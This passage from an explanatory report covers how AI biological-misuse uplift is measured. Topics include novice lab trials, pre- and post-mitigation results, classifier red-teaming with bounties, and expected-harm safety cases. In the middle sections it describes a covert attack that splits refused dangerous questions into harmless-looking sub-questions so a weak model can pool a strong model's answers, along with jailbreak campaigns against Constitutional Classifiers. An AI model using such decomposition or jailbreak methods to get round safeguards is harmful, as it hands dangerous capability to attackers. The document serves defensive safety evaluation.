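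The Active Site trial suggests that evaluators need both records of the work and a comparison with a large enough control group. The trial's notebooks and conversations explained the failures in the DNA task far better than its P value did, but only such a comparison can show whether the models helped.

### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

Both trials bear on a dispute about tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgement that are hard to write down or teach. If dangerous biology depends on such knowledge, a model that answers every written question may still add little to what a novice can do. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses muscle memory and sense memory, and argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship rather than reading.

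Brent and McKelvey (2025) respond in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments based on this idea may create false confidence. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that an outsider can succeed at difficult practical work, but not how many others tried and failed, and skill in chemistry may not carry over to keeping cells alive.

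In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn manual techniques such as measuring liquids. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented problems takes years. They think that the simplest routes to misuse require mainly the basic skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence.

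The Active Site results support Jia and colleagues' distinction between easy and hard skills. Growing cells was thought to rely heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet succeeded without a teacher. About 94% of participants failed to complete the full set of core tasks, which shows that learning individual skills doesn't quickly enable someone to finish a whole project. However, the trial's eight weeks were short by Jia and colleagues' estimates, and a determined adversary might practise for much longer.

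The trial can't show how much protection remains in the real world. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real project harder. It also separated the tasks, so nobody had to carry their own results from one stage to the next. But participants couldn't study outside the sessions or ask other people for help, and a real adversary could do both.

### Keeping up with new models

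Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. In a post by one of the researchers, METR, an AI evaluation organisation that collaborated on the trial, says that developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, too little time for a laboratory trial. It therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests that developers run before each release still predict what people can do.

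Such a schedule assumes that a developer can strengthen its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. The developer can do that for a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the post's figure of $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench questions. Finding capable staff was harder than raising the money, since four people had to work on the trial for over a year. Once participants are in place, adding another model costs relatively little.

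The post warns that trials may underestimate what models make possible. Many participants were slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture that might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Other companies may build tools that make the same model more useful. The trial also addressed only one threat, a novice doing standard laboratory work. Teams of experts working on new weapons would be much harder to study, partly because success at original research is hard to define.

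Safeguards also take time to build. The post estimates that recent filters for chemical, biological and nuclear topics probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a developer that waited until a trial found danger would have no safeguards while it built them. It recommends that developers build and test safeguards beforehand and decide in advance which results would require their use.

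## Measuring the uplift that remains with safeguards on

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it would help an adversary who has to get past its safeguards. Uplift trials often switch the safeguards off, so they measure how much the model could help but not how much of that help an adversary could get. Refusal tests leave the safeguards on but don't measure how much the answers would help.

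In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the model without its safeguards raised the average score on weapon plans from 25% to 63%. Suppose Anthropic had repeated the trial with safeguards on, and the average had been 30%. The safeguards would have removed 33 of the 38 percentage points of uplift and left five, which couldn't be determined from a refusal rate alone.

At least one developer's release decisions now depend on the risk that remains with safeguards on. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to companies' safety frameworks, records that this developer used to rule out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk level, but now allows release if tested safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. A trial without safeguards can therefore no longer settle the decision.

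### Results before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that safety results from only before or only after mitigation are misleading. Results before mitigation show what an adversary could gain if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model's weights, while results after mitigation show whether the safeguards work.

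FAR.AI's summary of the argument, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, compares four older models by their accuracy on chemistry questions too harmless to trigger refusals and by the share of dangerous chemistry requests they answered.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
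| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

On a refusal test, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would look similarly safe, but someone who stole o1's weights would get a much more knowledgeable model. GPT-4o was far more willing to help than o1, yet the two would score equally on a knowledge test.

Multiplying the two columns still wouldn't give the remaining uplift, because a model may be more capable on the requests it answers than on the ones it refuses, and an adversary can reword a refused request and try again. To measure it, the evaluator would have to run the same test on both versions of the model.

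FAR.AI's survey of developers in early 2025 found that OpenAI had reported results from before and after mitigation for o1. Anthropic had published only results from before mitigation for Claude 3.5, and Google only results from after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model.

In their 2026 system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic each published judgements of what their models could do and results on harmful requests. But a judgement and a refusal rate have no common scale, so a reader can't subtract one from the other to find how much uplift remains with safeguards on.

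### Questions that only a strong model can answer

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the help a model gives while its safeguards are on. Their paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, is an earlier version of the study that later tested GPT-5. They define misuse uplift as the capacity for harm that an attacker gains from a model, beyond what the attacker's own knowledge and tools allow. Their attacker already has a weak model that refuses nothing and wants help from a strong model that refuses dangerous requests.

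Existing tests couldn't measure this uplift. One small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could complete more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, so an attacker who had it would gain little from a stronger model. Strong models answered almost all the questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, so those questions didn't test the safeguards. Brown and colleagues therefore built a new set of questions in four steps:

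1. A strong model rewrote WMDP questions to make them harder and more dangerous.
2. Several strong models without refusals answered the new questions, and the researchers kept only those on which all the models agreed.
3. They kept only the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused.
4. They kept only those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

The test used 50 biology questions selected from about 4,800 candidates. Asked directly, both o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 90% of them. On its own, the attacker's weak model did little better than guessing. When it asked the strong model about harmless-looking parts of each problem and combined the replies, its accuracy rose by about 35 percentage points.

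The uplift differed greatly between models with similar refusal rates. The attacker answered 68.8% of the questions correctly with help from o3 and 46.0% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only 50 questions, each figure could be off by about 13 points either way, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

Brown and colleagues also ran a check that the original tests of impermissible information leakage had lacked, in which a weak model answered its own sub-questions. Its accuracy didn't improve as the number of sub-questions grew, but it rose steadily when a strong model answered them. The gain must therefore have come from the strong model's knowledge and not from breaking the problem into parts.

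The filter selected questions on which a strong model had the most to add, so the 35 points are not an estimate of real-world uplift. The answers treated as correct were those that other models agreed on, so some may be wrong.

### Looking across a user's queries

Brown and colleagues tested whether a defence could detect the attack. Llama Guard 3, which judged each query alone, had an AUC of 0.60 on the sub-questions, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the sub-questions raised its AUC on them to 0.76.

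The next defence tested, called a stateful defence, keeps each user's most suspicious queries and evaluates them alongside the new one. The trained Llama Guard improved only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79, but Llama 3 70B went from 0.71 to 0.86. A more capable model seems better able to recognise a pattern spread over many queries.

These results depend on how much of a user's activity is harmful. When users mixed a few harmful queries with many ordinary ones, every detector raised many more false alarms. The defence also requires the developer to link all of one person's queries, which may come from several accounts.

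### Scoring answers against an unguarded model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check both users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, preferably using one method for all ten.

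The evaluators graded each answer by how much of the unguarded model's information it contained:

1. A version of the model without safeguards answered each question.
2. A language model turned the main information in those answers into a checklist.
3. A grader counted how many items on the checklist an attacker's answer covered.
4. The evaluators compared this count with the unguarded model's average.

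At the half-detail threshold, an answer with six items would count as a success if the unguarded model covered 12 on average. A stricter threshold required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions at half detail, although nine answered more than six. At the stricter threshold, no report answered more than five, and the best attacker answered six across all their reports.

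The unguarded model also provided a baseline for measuring the safeguards' effect. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for the model that refused nothing and about 14% for the model with ordinary refusal training, so refusal training had stopped very few attacks. The rate was low even without refusals because many attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. The classifiers reduced the success rate to 0.5%.

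A checklist score can overstate or understate the danger of an answer. Many of the best-scoring attackers asked for something less harmful or got very long answers that happened to mention many of the items, so Sharma and colleagues think those answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. But an answer that covers only half the items may still include the one detail an adversary was missing.

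Sharma and colleagues also used a simple model to connect the scores to uplift. In it, an attacker must complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If there were ten steps and each required a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They also allow for partial answers, and they present the model only as an illustration. It assumes the steps are independent, but one good jailbreak could get answers for many steps at once. An attacker might also find the missing answers in a library.

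This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. A later version designed to block chemical weapons requests added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and still blocked over 95% of a new set of automated attacks.

### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) tested four versions using eight questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

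| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Judges each answer together with its question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last column measures the burden on ordinary users, so a lower refusal rate is better there. Protection is measured by how detailed the answers are. The final version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost far less to run than the previous generation.

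The evidence that it is also safer is weaker than it looks in the table. If the first and last versions were equally vulnerable, the last would appear safer by at least this much about 15% of the time. The rate per query also depends on how attackers work, since anyone who submits thousands of hopeless queries lowers it. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can reuse it, so a vulnerability that takes 200,000 queries to find could soon be available to everyone.

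The time needed to find a vulnerability is a better measure of the effort an attack requires. Attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four methods that got answers to all eight questions on the previous generation. The only such method found for the second version took 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the third version, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a complete jailbreak for the final version may likewise be due to who was looking for one.

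### From attackers' time to expected harm

Thirty hours of work might deter a curious student but not someone prepared to spend a year on a weapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to relate the two. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

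The developer first gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how long its members take to obtain each answer. Graders score the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Instead of banning the red team's accounts, the developer adds to the recorded time the time a banned attacker would need to get a new account.

Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harmful project each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long attackers persist before giving up, and their chance of success, p(t), after t weeks. The expected annual harm is

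R = a × D × (average of p(t) over all attackers)

The uplift with safeguards on is the difference between this harm with the protected model and without it:

U = R(safeguards on) − R(no model)

The paper's printed formula for R(no model) uses the success curve for the unprotected model, which is evidently a misprint.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker makes Q requests a week when there are no safeguards, r requests take r/Q weeks. If getting past the safeguards takes a further E(r) weeks, then

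p_on(r/Q + E(r)) = p_off(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but later.

Suppose 100 people attempt a project each year and each success causes $10 million of damage. Sixty give up after ten weeks and the other 40 after 30 weeks. With an unprotected model, they would make five requests a week. The red team finds that the safeguards add two working days to each request, so a week's requests now take three weeks. Someone who persists for 30 weeks gets only as far as an attacker with an unprotected model would in ten.

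| | No model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within 10 weeks | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Chance of success within 30 weeks | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected harm a year | $4 million | $52 million | $8 million |

The uplift is $48 million a year with safeguards off and $4 million with them on. If the red team had needed ten minutes to get each answer instead of two days, nearly all of the $48 million would remain. An attack success rate that allowed unlimited tries would be 100% in both cases, because the red team would eventually get every answer.

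The calculation rests on six assumptions:

- An attacker can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on the project.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
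- Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The independence assumption fails, for instance, if one attacker publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone. They therefore propose that the red team keep working after release and that the developer fix any serious weakness, or restrict access, within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because attackers still had to do the rest of the project. This reasoning wouldn't work for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

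The formula can also give a negative uplift. If each answer took four extra days to get, someone who persisted for 30 weeks would make only six weeks' progress, and their chance of success might be 0.5%. Their chance without the model is 1%, so they would presumably stop using it. The developer should therefore use the higher of the two chances.

Most of the inputs are expert estimates, which can be badly wrong, as the virologists' forecasts for the Active Site trial were. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it can't support a claim about trained scientists. The example still has an advantage over a refusal rate, because a critic can see which estimate matters most and replace it.

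### When the baseline moves

The "no model" column describes a world without this model, but other companies' models may be available there. Suppose a competitor releases one that gives attackers the same 2% chance of success within 30 weeks. Expected harm without the first developer's model rises from $4 million to $8 million, so that model's uplift falls from $4 million to zero, even though its safeguards haven't improved and the world is no safer.

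The same thing can happen over a series of releases. In this invented example, an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and always uses the most helpful model available:

| | Chance of success | Gain over the best earlier model | Gain over having no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second model | 6% | 2 points | 5 points |
| Third model | 7.5% | 1.5 points | 6.5 points |
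| Fourth model | 8.5% | 1 point | 7.5 points |

Each developer can truthfully report less uplift than the one before, while the attacker's chance of success keeps rising. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

Open-weight models make the problem more pressing because an attacker can use them without safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge.

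Brown and colleagues' method would be affected too, because it discards any question that a weak open model can answer. As open models improve, fewer questions would remain, and measured uplift on the old questions would shrink. They reply that a closed model could still help an attacker who had an equally capable open one, for example by running much faster or having better tools.

### Marginal risk or absolute capability

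Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. A developer shouldn't have to answer for harm that would have happened anyway. If a free model already gives an attacker the same help, strict safeguards on a new one may inconvenience vaccine researchers without protecting anyone. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than the total risk of a rare catastrophe.

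Some companies apply this reasoning to their competitors. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that, as of October 2025, at least six of 13 published safety frameworks referred to it in some form. Anthropic said in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework allowed a similar change only if it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

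Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is doubtful, since Jones and colleagues showed that an attacker can do more harm with a weak model and a strong one together than with either alone. A company would also have to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, when it often struggles to assess its own. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

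An absolute measure doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. It may be the capability a model reaches, or the risk it poses compared with a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, first estimates the risk in a world without language models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially.

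A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Evaluators cannot recruit a control group from a world without language models, so they must estimate what people could have done there. An absolute limit may also require one developer to keep expensive safeguards that attackers avoid by using a different model.

The two measures suit different decisions. The fourth developer in the example can fairly say that it added only one point, and that figure matters when it chooses its own safeguards. A government deciding whether to screen orders for dangerous materials needs to know the total of 7.5 points. A developer should therefore publish both figures and name the baseline for each.

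For open-weight models, the result without safeguards is usually the more relevant one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting more cautious limits for these models before release. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so its release permanently raises the baseline, which will make the marginal risk of every later model look smaller.
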